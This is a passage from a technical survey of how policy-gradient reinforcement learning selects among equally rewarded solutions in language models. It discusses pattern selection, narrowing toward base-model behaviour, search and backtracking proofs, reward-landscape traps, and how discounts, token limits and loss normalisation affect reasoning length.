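which is zero when two distributions agree and infinite when Q rules out something that P allows. With high probability, the divergence from the highest-entropy optimal policy to the trained one never exceeds

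log k + 1/(1 − γ)²

where k is the number of actions and γ the discount factor.

This preference is weaker than the paper's title suggests. With three actions and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 101. In a single state with two optimal actions, it would allow the probability of one of them to fall to about 10⁻⁸⁸. The theorem guarantees that no optimal action's probability shrinks to zero, but not that optimal actions become equally likely. Hu and colleagues need the first guarantee to show that the method keeps exploring without an explicit exploration bonus.

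Their setting also has no tie between short and long routes, because they require γ to be below 1, which rules out detours in the best policies. So their result concerns ties between equally fast routes.

### What training teaches about unseen starting points

Policies can also tie by doing equally well on the training problems while differing elsewhere. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) analyses this for a system whose state is a vector x. At each step the system moves from x to Ax + BKx. The matrices A and B are fixed, and training adjusts the controller K, starting from zero. The cost is the sum of the squared lengths of the states over a run of H steps, so the best controller sends the state to zero immediately. If the training runs use only a few starting states, infinitely many controllers do this from all of them.

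Suppose a system swaps its two coordinates at every step, B is the identity matrix, and training starts only from (1, 0) with H = 2. After one gradient step with a learning rate of ¼, the controller sends (1, 0) to zero, which is optimal. The same step partly corrects (0, 1), which the controller now sends to (½, 0) instead of (1, 0). This happens because the uncontrolled system passed through (0, 1) after starting at (1, 0), so the gradient included a correction there.

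In a larger version of this example, the system cycles through D coordinates and training starts from only one. Compared with a controller that ignores all other directions, the learned controller's error on unseen starting states is smaller by a factor of at least

(H + D)² / (4(D − 1)²)

With five coordinates, this factor is about 10 for runs of 20 steps and 172 for runs of 100.

If A is also the identity matrix, a run from (1, 0) never leaves its axis, and the controller learns nothing about (0, 1). Razin and colleagues prove that, in general, the controller applies no correction in directions orthogonal to every state visited in training. For random systems, they prove some improvement on unseen states after a single gradient step, but the proof requires a learning rate that shrinks extremely fast as runs get longer.

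The controller with the smallest norm ignores unseen directions. In the two-coordinate example, its norm is 1, while the learned controller's norm is 1.12. Policy gradient therefore does not find the minimum-norm solution, unlike gradient descent on linear regression when it starts from zero. The difference arises because the states in the policy gradient depend on the controller.

This setting has exact gradients and no softmax, so an action gains no advantage from already being more likely. The choice depends on which states the system visits. Shuffling the vertices has a similar effect in the graph task, because it exposes the model to the forward step everywhere.

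### Selection by success rate

In language models, different ways of reasoning rarely succeed equally often. If a model first picks a reasoning pattern r and then succeeds with a fixed probability s(r), the gradient flow becomes

dθ(r)/dt = p(r) × (s(r) − J)

so patterns that do better than the current average gain, and the others lose.

Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this account on number puzzles, long sums with nested brackets and difficult competition mathematics. They first trained models on 256 to 1,560 worked examples per task to teach them the format, then used PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move token probabilities. They sorted the responses into patterns, such as checking every inequality or checking only at the end, using fixed rules for the long sums and a language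 model for the other tasks.

Chen and colleagues measured a pattern's success rate by giving a model the beginning of a response that followed the pattern and letting the model finish it. After reinforcement learning, models used patterns with high success rates more often and those with low rates less often. On the number puzzles, each pattern's success rate hardly changed, so most of the improvement came from choosing better patterns.

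Of these tasks, the long sums come closest to testing efficiency, because their patterns correspond to solutions with different numbers of lines. The models converged on the most accurate pattern, but accuracy and length varied together, so this result cannot show whether length mattered apart from accuracy.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the best pattern eventually dominates under exact gradient flow if success rates stay fixed and each pattern has its own logit, but this can take very long. In one of their examples, the best pattern starts with a 5% share, the second best with 70% and a third with 25%. Suppose the patterns' success rates are 95%, 80% and 20%, respectively. The average is about 66%, and the second-best pattern's logit initially rises about seven times as fast as the best pattern's. The best pattern becomes dominant only after the average has risen enough to slow the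 rise of the second-best pattern's logit. The paper's bound on this delay grows faster than exponentially as the best pattern's initial share shrinks.

A penalty for drifting from the base model changes the outcome. If its strength is β, the policy with the highest penalised reward is

p(r) ∝ p₀(r) exp( s(r)/β )

where p₀ is the base model's distribution. With β = 0.001, a typical value according to Chen and colleagues, a pattern that succeeds one percentage point more often gains a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, in its odds. If two patterns succeed equally often, their odds stay exactly as they were. Chen and colleagues conclude that for very small β the model adopts the best pattern whatever the base model preferred, but this requires a single best pattern. In a tie, the penalised optimum for the three-answer example has a ratio of 5 to 3 for every positive β, whereas gradient flow without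 a penalty gives everything to answer 1.

### Selection by what the model already does

In other experiments, reinforcement learning concentrated a model's responses on those the base model was already likely to produce. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* trained three models with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the share of Minerva benchmark problems that each model solved in one try and within 256 tries.

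| Model | One try: before → after | 256 tries: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.8% → 24.0% | 70.7% → 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 11.6% → 29.4% | 66.9% → 60.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.3% → 15.8% | 49.3% → 50.7% |

Across four benchmarks and three models, accuracy on a single try rose in all 12 comparisons, while the share of problems solved within many tries fell in 10. These figures count problems solved, so they do not directly show a model dropping one correct solution for another. The paper's probability measurements are closer to direct evidence of this. As training went on, the models' outputs became more probable under the base model, and correct solutions sampled from the base model became less probable under the trained one.

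In the same experiments, Qwen2.5-Math models at first solved some problems by writing code and others in ordinary language, but they gradually stopped writing code during training. Language was initially more accurate than code on the training problems, and the models came to use it on Minerva too, even though code was initially more accurate there.

In a follow-up, the same group trained only on problems where the model's most probable response was wrong, and added a penalty for losing the base model's behaviours. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 71.7% of Minerva problems within 256 tries, more than the base model, and 30.4% in a single try. The group made both changes at once, so the result does not show which mattered more.

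*Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this narrowing for a simplified model of reasoning, in which a chain of thought is a path through layers of states. An easy path uses only common transitions, and a hard path includes at least one rare transition. Without a penalty for drifting, standard policy gradient methods eventually drive the probability of every hard path towards zero, even when it is the only correct path for some problems.

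In the simulation, the ratio of easy to hard paths among the model's valid responses was 2.7 to 1 before training and 27.5 to 1 after REINFORCE. With a drift penalty it was 2.9 to 1, and rejecting problems that the model already solved gave nearly the same ratio. Both remedies also left more invalid responses, 37% with the drift penalty and 33% with rejection, compared with 2% for REINFORCE.

But the proof assumes that a path's chance of being correct is proportional to its initial probability. Success rate and initial probability therefore always favour the same path, so the theorem cannot separate their effects. All paths also have the same number of steps, so "easy" here refers to how common a path is, not how short it is.

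*Echo Chamber* (2025) controls the base model's tendencies more directly, by pretraining models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters on known mixtures of mathematical text. The training data of publicly released models are usually secret, so one can only guess which tendencies they had before reinforcement learning. In the controlled models, reinforcement learning amplified one mode of output from the mixture and suppressed the others.

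Policy gradient can favor problems the model is already better at solving, as well as methods it already uses more often. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) first trained an image classifier on digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then applied GRPO. Coverage (the share of images the model could classify correctly within several tries) shrank after GRPO, but not when GRPO started from random parameters, so the drop depended on what the classifier had learned before.

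They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems grouped by difficulty. The next table gives the share of test problems solved in 128 tries after 512 updates.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

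Training on hard problems avoided most of the narrowing but improved on the base model by at most about one percentage point. With 2,048 updates, the model solved more of the problems that the base model could not solve, but it forgot easier ones and its overall coverage fell. Training can therefore overcome an initial advantage, though with difficulty.

### Closeness to the base model

A third proposal, from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), is that among the many ways to solve a new task, online reinforcement learning favours those with a small KL divergence from the original model. The paper argues that this is why reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised training.

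The three-answer example shows that "nearest solution" is a fair approximation for a short training run and a poor one for a very long run without a penalty. At time 100, the divergence from the trained policy to the base model is 0.28 under exact gradient flow, compared with 0.19 for the nearest policy with the same error rate. Exact gradient flow eventually gives only answer 1, at a divergence of 0.69. The closest policy to the base model that never gives the wrong answer keeps the two correct answers in their original ratio of 5 to 3, at a divergence of 0.22.

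Reinforcement learning also appears to keep a model's parameters close to their starting values. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared published models with the versions they were trained from. Reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of stored weights unchanged, compared with between 0.6% and 18.8% for supervised training. Part of this is due to rounding, because the models store weights in a 16-bit format in which very small changes disappear. Most of the apparent sparsity vanished at a higher learning rate.

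Rounding does not as easily explain which weights change. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same starting model with different data and algorithms. In one set of attention weights, an average of 58% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. So the starting model partly determines which weights reinforcement learning changes.

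The primacy-bias study measured closeness in another way. It replaced each trained model with a linear approximation around its base model and computed the KL divergence between the two. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, the divergence was between 0.04 and 0.13. For two supervised models it was 12.7 and 17.9. The comparisons used different data and base models, so they do not isolate the training method. (The study's table also lists 69.5% of weights as unchanged for a supervised model, Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT. Zhu and colleagues give 0.6% for that model and 69.5% for the one later trained from it by reinforcement learning, so this is probably a copying error.)

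Small changes in parameters can still produce large changes in behaviour. In the restricted graph model, changing a single number can turn a chain traversal into a wandering walk. Sparse updates are therefore weak evidence about which procedure a model has learned.

### Improvement without an informative reward

If the reward is a coin toss, J is one half for every policy and the exact gradient is zero, so idealised policy gradient would learn nothing. Yet Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially on mathematics benchmarks even when trained with random or incorrect rewards, as *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts.

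One explanation involves clipping, the limit that PPO and GRPO place on changes to token probabilities. Clipping makes the update differ from the true gradient, so the average update may not be zero even when the reward is random. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes the entropy of the model's outputs. A model whose most likely answers are already good can score higher by giving them more often.

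Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this area to such contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* traces the gains to parts of the network that retrieve memorised answers. The two explanations are compatible, since sharper sampling would also make the model give a memorised answer more often.

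A rise in accuracy does not prove that the reward selected a better procedure. An experiment on efficiency needs a run with random rewards to measure how much of any shift towards short solutions comes from the training algorithm alone.

### When the explanations agree

Success rate, initial probability and number of steps often favour the same solution. If each step has a 1% chance of ruining the answer, a 3-step solution succeeds 97% of the time and a 300-step solution 5% of the time, so policy gradient favours the shorter one because it is more reliable. This error rate has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.99. The jump risk in the graph task works the same way.

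The next table compares a short and a long route in four cases. The last column gives the outcome of exact gradient flow without a drift penalty, assuming each route has its own logit and some other responses still fail.

| Base model prefers | More reliable route | Route with fewer steps | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | Short | Short |
| Long | Short | Short | Short, perhaps after a long delay |
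| Short | Long | Short | Long, perhaps after a long delay |
| Long | Equal | Short | Long |

Because of this delay, policy gradient can appear to favor the model's usual route even when it is slowly shifting toward a more successful one. Suppose the better route has a small initial probability p and a success rate higher by Δ. If these are the only two routes, gradient flow takes a time of about 1/(2Δp) to make the better route common. For Δ = 0.2, that time is 25 if p is 10% and 2.5 million if p is one in a million. With sampled rollouts, the model may never try the better route.

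The last row is the real test of a preference for efficiency, but none of these language-model experiments includes it. The test would need two procedures with equal success rates and different lengths, and two base models, one initially more likely to use the short procedure and the other the long one. A preference for efficiency would lead both models to the short procedure, while selection by initial probability would leave each with the procedure it was initially more likely to use.

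The calculation for separate logits also does not carry over directly to a model that generates steps, because the result depends on how rollouts are grouped. Even for the walk that steps backward 60% of the time, the likeliest single rollout from the first vertex to the end is the direct one, since each detour multiplies the rollout's probability by more factors below one. On a chain with ten edges, the direct rollout still has a probability of only 0.4⁹, or about 0.03%, and nearly all successful rollouts contain detours. If every complete rollout had its own logit, policy gradient would favor the direct rollout and the walk would eventually become a traversal, but if there were one logit for "direct" and one for "wandering", it would favor wandering.

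A Transformer has neither arrangement, since every rollout reuses the same parameters for its steps. Theorem 2 of Ran-Milo and colleagues accounts for this sharing, but it assumes a base model that already prefers forward to backward steps. Because forward steps are also the more efficient ones, the theorem does not show what policy gradient would do from a base model that prefers backward steps.

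## Proofs for search, backtracking and other step-by-step tasks

Theorem 2 of Ran-Milo and colleagues covers a single task. Other theorists have proved that policy gradient can also teach models to search trees, backtrack from dead ends, plan routes and compute Boolean functions. Such a proof bears on efficiency only if the model could have earned the same reward with more steps. None of the theorems below shows that policy gradient favours the shorter procedure in that case. In most of them, either all successful solutions are equally long or the reward penalises extra steps.

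### Searching a hidden tree

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that looks for a goal in a tree it cannot see. Every node has either k children or none, and the goal is one of the leaves. At each step the agent observes which node it is at and whether that node is internal, a wrong leaf or the goal. It then moves down to a child or up to the parent. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1.

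The natural solution is depth-first search, which goes down to a leaf and, if the leaf is wrong, backs up to the nearest node with an untried child. A small Transformer with two attention heads can implement this. One head looks up the moves the agent has already made from the current node and lowers their logits. The other raises the logit of moving up at a wrong leaf and lowers it at internal nodes. Once the first head has lowered the logits of all k children, moving up becomes the most likely move.

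Yang and colleagues prove that policy gradient with exact gradients finds such weights in two stages. All parameters start at zero, so every move is equally likely at first. The first stage uses trees of depth 1, on which the model learns to return from a wrong leaf and to avoid repeating itself. These trees have no internal node except the root, so the model doesn't learn to back out of an internal node whose children have all failed. After this stage, its success rate on a tree of depth l is at most of order 1/k^(l−1). The second stage uses trees of depth 2 and adjusts only the matrix that suppresses earlier moves, which teaches the model to back out of these nodes. The trained model succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε on every tree up to a chosen maximum depth.

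Unlike the theorem on the graph task, this proof does not need a base model that already prefers the right moves. But the environment rules out slow solutions. An episode ends without a reward if the agent makes the same move twice from the same node, so the agent can never re-enter a branch it has left. If it leaves a branch too early, it may miss the goal. Every policy that always succeeds is therefore a depth-first search, and such policies can differ only in the order they try each node's children.

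If the goal is equally likely to be in every branch, the order in which the agent tries the branches does not affect the expected length. In a tree with three leaves below the root, the agent finds the goal after 1, 3 or 5 moves, which averages 3 for any order. If the leaves hold the goal with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, trying them in that order takes 2 moves on average, and the reverse order takes 4. Without discounting, the agent's expected reward is 1 in either order. With a discount factor of 0.9 that applies from the second move, it is 0.91 in the first order and 0.74 in the reverse.

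Yang and colleagues prove that trying likelier branches first is the only optimal policy when the discount factor is below 1 but close enough to it. They do not prove that policy gradient finds this policy, although it did in their experiments. The preference for short searches comes from the discount, so the regularisation is explicit.

In the supervised setting, *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that a two-layer Transformer trained with gradient flow can learn depth-first search on directed graphs. The training data are written-out searches, so they already specify the procedure.

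### Backing out of dead ends

*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) compares reinforcement learning with imitation of shortest paths. The graph forks into W branches, each ending in a leaf, and one leaf is the target. Each branch contains K "diamonds", pairs of nodes joined by L parallel edges. The model is a table that gives the probability of each next edge, given the current edge and direction of travel. These probabilities don't depend on the target, so the model has to try branches until it finds the right one.

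Shortest paths contain only forward moves. A model that imitates them learns to go forward almost every time, but on the way back from a wrong leaf it still chooses among the available edges with equal probability. After crossing a diamond backwards, it has one edge towards the fork and L edges back across the diamond. If it picks one of those L edges, its learned preference for forward moves takes it all the way to the wrong leaf again. For three diamonds with five edges each, the recursion in Wei and Kim's proof gives an average of about 1,580 steps from the leaf to the fork, compared with 7 by the direct route.

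The model trained by reinforcement learning learns to keep going in whichever direction it is heading. Its expected time to find the target is proportional to WK. Wei and Kim give the imitating model's time as order WLᴷ, but their recursion implies somewhat faster growth for fixed L, because each additional diamond multiplies the time by about (L + 1)²/L, or 7.2 for L = 5. With 15 diamonds per branch, the imitating model would need about 30 trillion steps to leave one wrong branch. In an experiment with 15 branches of this size, the model trained by reinforcement learning eventually needed 900 steps on average to reach the target.

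Slow solutions were available in this task, since a model that wanders will eventually reach the target. The reward is 1 for reaching the target, minus a penalty for every step. A rollout stops only when it reaches the target, so every rollout earns the 1, and without the penalty the exact policy gradient would be zero. The theorem therefore shows that training can find an efficient procedure when the reward explicitly penalises each step.

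The proof also uses an unusual update, sign gradient flow, in which every logit moves at the same speed and only the sign of its gradient matters. Exponentially small gradients, which stall training on long chains in the graph task, would not slow this update down. Progress is still unsteady at first, because a model heading towards the fork may be returning from a wrong leaf or may have turned round by accident on the right branch. In the middle of a branch, the gradient can therefore favour turning round again until forward moves become reliable.

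The exponential gap depends on the training data more than on the choice between supervised and reinforcement learning. Wei and Kim prove that supervised training on the second model's rollouts, which include backtracking, also reduces the expected time to order WK. Without further training, the imitating model's time falls to order WKL if a separate program stops it from using any edge twice in the same direction.

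### Many valid routes with the same reward

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that learns a fixed directed graph from example paths, then trains by policy gradient to write a path from a given start to a given target. The reward is 1 if every step follows an edge and the path ends at the target, so routes of different lengths can earn the same reward. The policy gradient theorems assume that the next-node logits depend only on the target and the current node.

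Wang and colleagues prove that, without a drift penalty, the policy gradient loss equals the supervised loss on the model's own correct paths. The probability of an invalid path tends to zero on the training pairs. The distribution over valid next nodes also becomes more uneven on average, even after accuracy has reached 100%. In experiments on a graph of 100 nodes, a one-layer Transformer ended up producing a single path for each pair. Once the variety of paths had fallen, further training lowered accuracy on unseen pairs. A drift penalty preserved more variety but limited training accuracy.

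The theorems do not establish whether the surviving path is short. As in the earlier three-answer example, the exact gradient is zero once every available choice succeeds, so any further loss of variety comes only from sampling noise. Suppose a model chooses between a 2-step route and a 20-step route, both valid. Whichever route it samples earns a reward of 1 and becomes more likely. These changes average to zero, but random fluctuations gradually drive the two logits apart, and either route can become dominant. Subtracting a baseline of 1 from the reward would stop this, because every advantage would then be zero.

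Earlier in training, a shorter route may have an advantage because the model has fewer chances to take an invalid step. The experiments did not test this, since they measured accuracy and the number of distinct correct paths, not path length.

Wang and colleagues also analysed Q-learning, which trains the logit for each node to estimate the future reward of choosing it. If the reward also penalises steps that do not follow an edge, the logits of all valid next nodes converge to 1. The model then keeps its variety of paths, including detours, because without a discount an edge straight to the target gets the same score as the first step of a longer route.

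### When an outcome reward reinforces a step

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, derived a general condition for learning the right steps from an outcome reward. Their model applies S operations in a row, choosing each from a fixed set, and a program checks only the final output. For each operation at each step, they define the task-advantage ratio

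ρ = P(success if the model chooses the operation) / P(success if it chooses another)

The model trains only on its successful rollouts, and the expected change in the operation's logit is proportional to

P(chosen | success) × (1 − P(chosen)) × (1 − 1/ρ)

Training therefore makes an operation more likely if ρ is above 1 and less likely if ρ is below 1. Suppose that, throughout training, ρ is at least 1 + α for the correct operation at every step and below 1 for all others. Barzilai and colleagues prove that the model then learns the correct sequence in a number of updates that grows roughly as S²(1 + 1/α).

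The size of α depends on the problem. If each wrong operation multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor below one, α does not shrink as the sequence gets longer. For the parity of a hidden subset of d bits, α is only 1/2^(d−1) when the base model chooses at random, because a single wrong choice leaves the answer correct only half the time.

The base model can also determine which solution training reaches. In one example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two digits. The checker accepts 1, 1 for either prompt but accepts 2, 2 only if the prompt is 1. Suppose the model writes 1 with probability p at each step. A rollout that starts with 1 succeeds with probability p, and one that starts with 2 succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. These probabilities are equal at p = 1/3. With exact gradients, training from a higher p leads to perfect accuracy, while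 training from a lower p leads to 2, 2 and an accuracy of one half.

Both answers in this example have two digits, and the theory fixes the number of steps in general. But the ratio also helps explain the preference for forward steps in the graph task. Suppose a model is three edges from the end of its chain, has a 10% chance of a long jump at each later step, and otherwise steps forward. After a forward step, two edges remain, and the chance of success is ½ + ½ × 0.9², or 0.905. After a backward step, four edges remain, and the chance is 0.828. The ratio for the forward step is about 1.09. If the chance of a long jump is 0.01%, the ratio is only about 1.0001. As with the per-token credit of Pang and Wang, a detour matters only as far as it lowers the chance of success.

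Rewarding every step removes the need to infer each step's value from the final answer. In *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently*, Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer Transformer to compute the parity, AND or OR of k relevant bits among d input bits. With k = 8, the model combines the relevant bits in pairs to get four results, then combines those in pairs to get two, then one. For each result, it has to learn which two positions to attend to. The reward for each result depends on whether it is correct given the model's previous results.

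Lyu and colleagues prove that a single large update, using only the signs of the gradient, brings the attention weights for the whole chain arbitrarily close to their optimal values. But when the reward depends only on the final answer, the gradient for parity contains exponentially little information about which bits are relevant.

No slower procedure is available to the model, because a built-in mask lets each level read only the level below, and the reward follows the same scheme. The theory also covers a serial procedure that adds one relevant bit at a time and takes seven rounds instead of three for k = 8. That procedure requires a different mask, so the designer selects the procedure by choosing the mask, before training begins.

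### A reward landscape without traps

Policy gradient might also fail by getting stuck in a trap, a suboptimal policy from which every path to a better one first lowers the expected reward. Rubin and Ringel (2026) proved in *RLVR Landscapes for Iterated Multiplications Can Be Benign* that one family of step-by-step tasks has no traps.

The input is a sequence of T symbols from an alphabet of size q. The model must combine them from left to right using a quasigroup operation, which is one whose table contains every symbol exactly once in each row and column. Addition modulo 5 is an example. The model writes one token per input symbol and receives a reward of 1 if the last token is the correct result, with no direct reward for the other tokens.

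The model in the theorem is a table instead of a Transformer. Each cell corresponds to a combination of step number, current input symbol and previous output token, and contains a probability for each possible next token. Rubin and Ringel call a table a "code" if it always outputs the same token from a given cell.

They recast this problem as a spin glass, a physical system of many units, called spins, whose interactions conflict, so its energy can have many local minima. Each cell becomes a spin, and the token it outputs becomes the spin's state. A code is a configuration of all the spins, and its energy is minus its expected reward. Temperature corresponds to the strength τ of an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that rewards the model for spreading its probability over several tokens.

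The translation lets Rubin and Ringel study a finite set of codes instead of a continuum of policies. A rollout uses each cell at most once, so the expected reward is linear in the probabilities of any one cell. If a cell mixes two tokens at a local maximum, both tokens must give the same expected reward, and moving all the probability to either one leaves the reward unchanged. Repeating this for every cell turns the policy into a code with the same reward.

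It also gives a limit on what training can achieve with an entropy bonus. The training loss, which is minus the reward and minus the bonus, can never fall below the free energy

F = −τ log Z

where Z is the sum of exp(J/τ) over all codes and J is a code's expected reward. For parity, Rubin and Ringel calculate Z exactly. With ten input bits there are about 275 billion codes, of which 512 are perfect and 99.3% are right exactly half the time. For long inputs, codes at chance level dominate Z when τ exceeds 1/(6T log 2), because they are so numerous. This threshold is about 0.024 for T = 10.

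### How the proof escapes a bad code

When the input symbols are independent and uniformly distributed, one can turn any code into a perfect code by changing one cell at a time without ever lowering the reward (Rubin and Ringel, Theorem 4.1). The main obstacle is a collision, in which the model writes the same token for two different running results and later steps cannot recover the distinction.

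There are q possible results and q tokens, so if two results share a token, some other token is unused. No rollout uses the cells that would follow the unused token, so changing them does not affect any rollout. The proof first sets those cells to the best continuation for one of the two results, then gives that result the unused token. Repeating this gives every result its own token, and correcting the last step then makes the code perfect.

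Policy gradient may not follow this path, even though it exists. The gradient is exactly zero for a cell that no rollout uses, so gradient training cannot make the preparatory changes. Rubin and Ringel therefore compared two methods on tables. A Monte Carlo search proposed random changes to single cells and accepted those that did not lower the reward. An idealised version of RLVR repeatedly adjusted the cells' probabilities using exact expected rewards. In a third set of runs, they added resets to RLVR, periodically redrawing 2% of the cells at random. The table shows how many runs reached a perfect reward.

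| Task | Monte Carlo | RLVR | RLVR with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, 10 inputs | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Addition modulo 5, 8 inputs | 60 of 60 | 17 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| Another five-symbol operation, 8 inputs | 60 of 60 | 23 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Same operation, 7 inputs, each cell also reads the next 3 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Rubin and Ringel attribute these failures to plateaus. Monte Carlo search can drift across a region of equal reward until it reaches higher reward, whereas RLVR tends to stop there. Noisy gradients did not cause the failures, because the idealised RLVR had no gradient noise. In the last row, resets still raised the average reward from 0.76 to 0.94.

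### Shared weights and correlated inputs

The proof fails if the same cell is used for several steps, which Rubin and Ringel call weight tying. A token unused at one step may be used at another, so changing the cells that follow it can now affect the reward. Correcting a cell for one step can also make another step worse. When Rubin and Ringel tied the table in the last row above, none of 12 Monte Carlo runs reached a perfect reward. An exhaustive search confirmed that 11 of them had ended in traps.

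The model in the graph task shares its parameters across steps in this way, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Correlated inputs create traps because shortcuts earn reward. In a parity task where each bit repeated the previous one with probability 0.9, codes that ignored one input were right 90% of the time, and codes that ignored two were right 82% of the time. More than 99.99% of local maxima still had an exit that required no loss of reward, but about one Monte Carlo run in eight got trapped, so the few maxima without such an exit evidently trap runs from many starting points.

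### What the Transformer needed

Rubin and Ringel also trained a one-layer Transformer with about 791,000 parameters from random weights, rewarding only the last token. The model encodes positions, so it can behave differently at each step even though the steps share weights. It learned to reproduce random untied tables. They also followed parts of several Monte Carlo paths by fitting the network to one code after another. The reward never dropped on 159 of 180 moves between codes when they changed the network's weights in a straight line.

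Reinforcement learning still required a curriculum and a strong entropy bonus. The curriculum started with one input symbol and added another whenever accuracy passed 90%, while continuing to train on all shorter lengths. Rubin and Ringel describe the entropy bonus as one to two orders of magnitude stronger than usual. Every run with a coefficient of 0.1 or less was at chance level on eight-symbol inputs, but at 0.3, five of eight runs on addition modulo 5 and three of eight on the other five-symbol operation exceeded 95% accuracy.

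No single coefficient worked for every task. With a coefficient of 0.3, accuracy on parity stayed at chance. With a coefficient of 1, all five runs on addition modulo 5 and two of five on parity succeeded, but accuracy on the other operation fell back to about chance. Training can therefore still be difficult and sensitive to its settings even when the landscape in the tabular model has no traps.

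### Why the landscape does not determine the solution

When several solutions earn a perfect reward, the absence of traps does not determine which one training finds. In the earlier example of one equation with two unknowns, the loss has no traps, but the solution that gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts.

Rubin and Ringel's task also has many perfect solutions, because the model can rename its intermediate tokens at any step as long as the next step decodes them correctly. With five symbols and eight inputs, this gives 120⁷ (about 360 trillion) equivalent codes. They all use eight tokens, so the theorem does not compare short procedures with long ones.

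In the restricted graph model, short and long procedures lie on the same nearly flat ridge of expected reward. With the parameter values used earlier, gradually raising β turns the chain traversal into the backward-leaning walk while the expected reward stays above 0.9999.

An entropy bonus would break this near-tie in favour of the walk. The traversal is almost deterministic, so its entropy is close to zero. The walk has an entropy of about 0.67 nats at each step in the middle of a chain, and it takes many more steps. If the bonus were as strong as the one Rubin and Ringel's Transformer needed, and were summed over the steps of a rollout, the walk would score far higher than the traversal.

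## Training settings that lengthen or shorten reasoning

Several training settings, including an entropy bonus, can change how much a model writes before it answers. These effects come from the reward or the update rule, and researchers can easily mistake them for an implicit bias.

### Why DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote more

DeepSeek-R1-Zero looks like a counterexample to a bias towards efficient reasoning, because its responses grew steadily longer during training under a reward for correct, properly formatted answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) compared its responses to 500 mathematics questions with those of its base model. The average length of correct responses rose from 621 characters before training to 4,965 after it, and that of incorrect responses rose from 1,039 to 8,206.

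*DeepSeek-R1* attributes the growth to "intrinsic adaptation", in which the model learns to check its work and explore alternatives. If this helps the model solve more problems, long and short solutions earn different rewards, so the growth does not contradict a bias that only chooses between equally rewarded solutions. But some of the extra text may be useless. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in the journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, that the final DeepSeek-R1 model still overthinks simpler questions.

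At step 8,200 of 10,400, the developers raised the response limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. Part of the jump in length may be an artefact, because the old limit would have cut a 40,000-token response to 32,768.

### Discounts, token limits and length penalties

On a chain with ten edges, the chain traversal takes an average of 10 steps, and two random walks take 38 and 630. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90 after 10 steps, 0.99³⁸ = 0.68 after 38 and 0.99⁶³⁰ = 0.002 after 630. The average discounted reward of each random walk is higher than the value at its average length, because the length varies and rollouts that finish early lose little reward.

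The table gives the average reward from the first vertex under three separate rules, ignoring the rare jumps to other vertices. With none of these rules, all three procedures would have an average reward of 1.

| Procedure | Average steps | Discount of 0.99 | Limit of 100 tokens | Penalty of 0.001 per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain traversal | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Walk, 60% forward | 38 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
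| Walk, 40% forward | 630 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

A token limit matters even when most responses stay well below it, as the middle row shows. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) notes that responses cut off by the limit receive no reward, even if their reasoning was sound. It reports that responses settled at about 9,000 tokens in one project with a limit of 24,000, and at about 5,000 in another with a limit of 16,000. The projects differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the limit's effect. *PAEC* (2026) acknowledges that its own limit of 3,072 tokens may have selected against long responses.

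Length penalties do not always keep responses short. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), a reward for short responses at first made Qwen3-4B write less without losing accuracy. Later in training, its responses grew longer again, mainly because the wrong ones did, even though the reward also favoured short wrong responses. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces the conflict between brevity and accuracy by optimising length only on problems where every sampled response is correct.

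### Dividing the loss by response length

GRPO in its usual form also contains a length preference. It averages the loss over the tokens of each response, which divides the response's advantage by its length. With 4 correct answers out of 16, for which the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58, each token gets the following weight:

| Response | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.0087 | 0.0017 |
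| Wrong | −0.0029 | −0.0006 |

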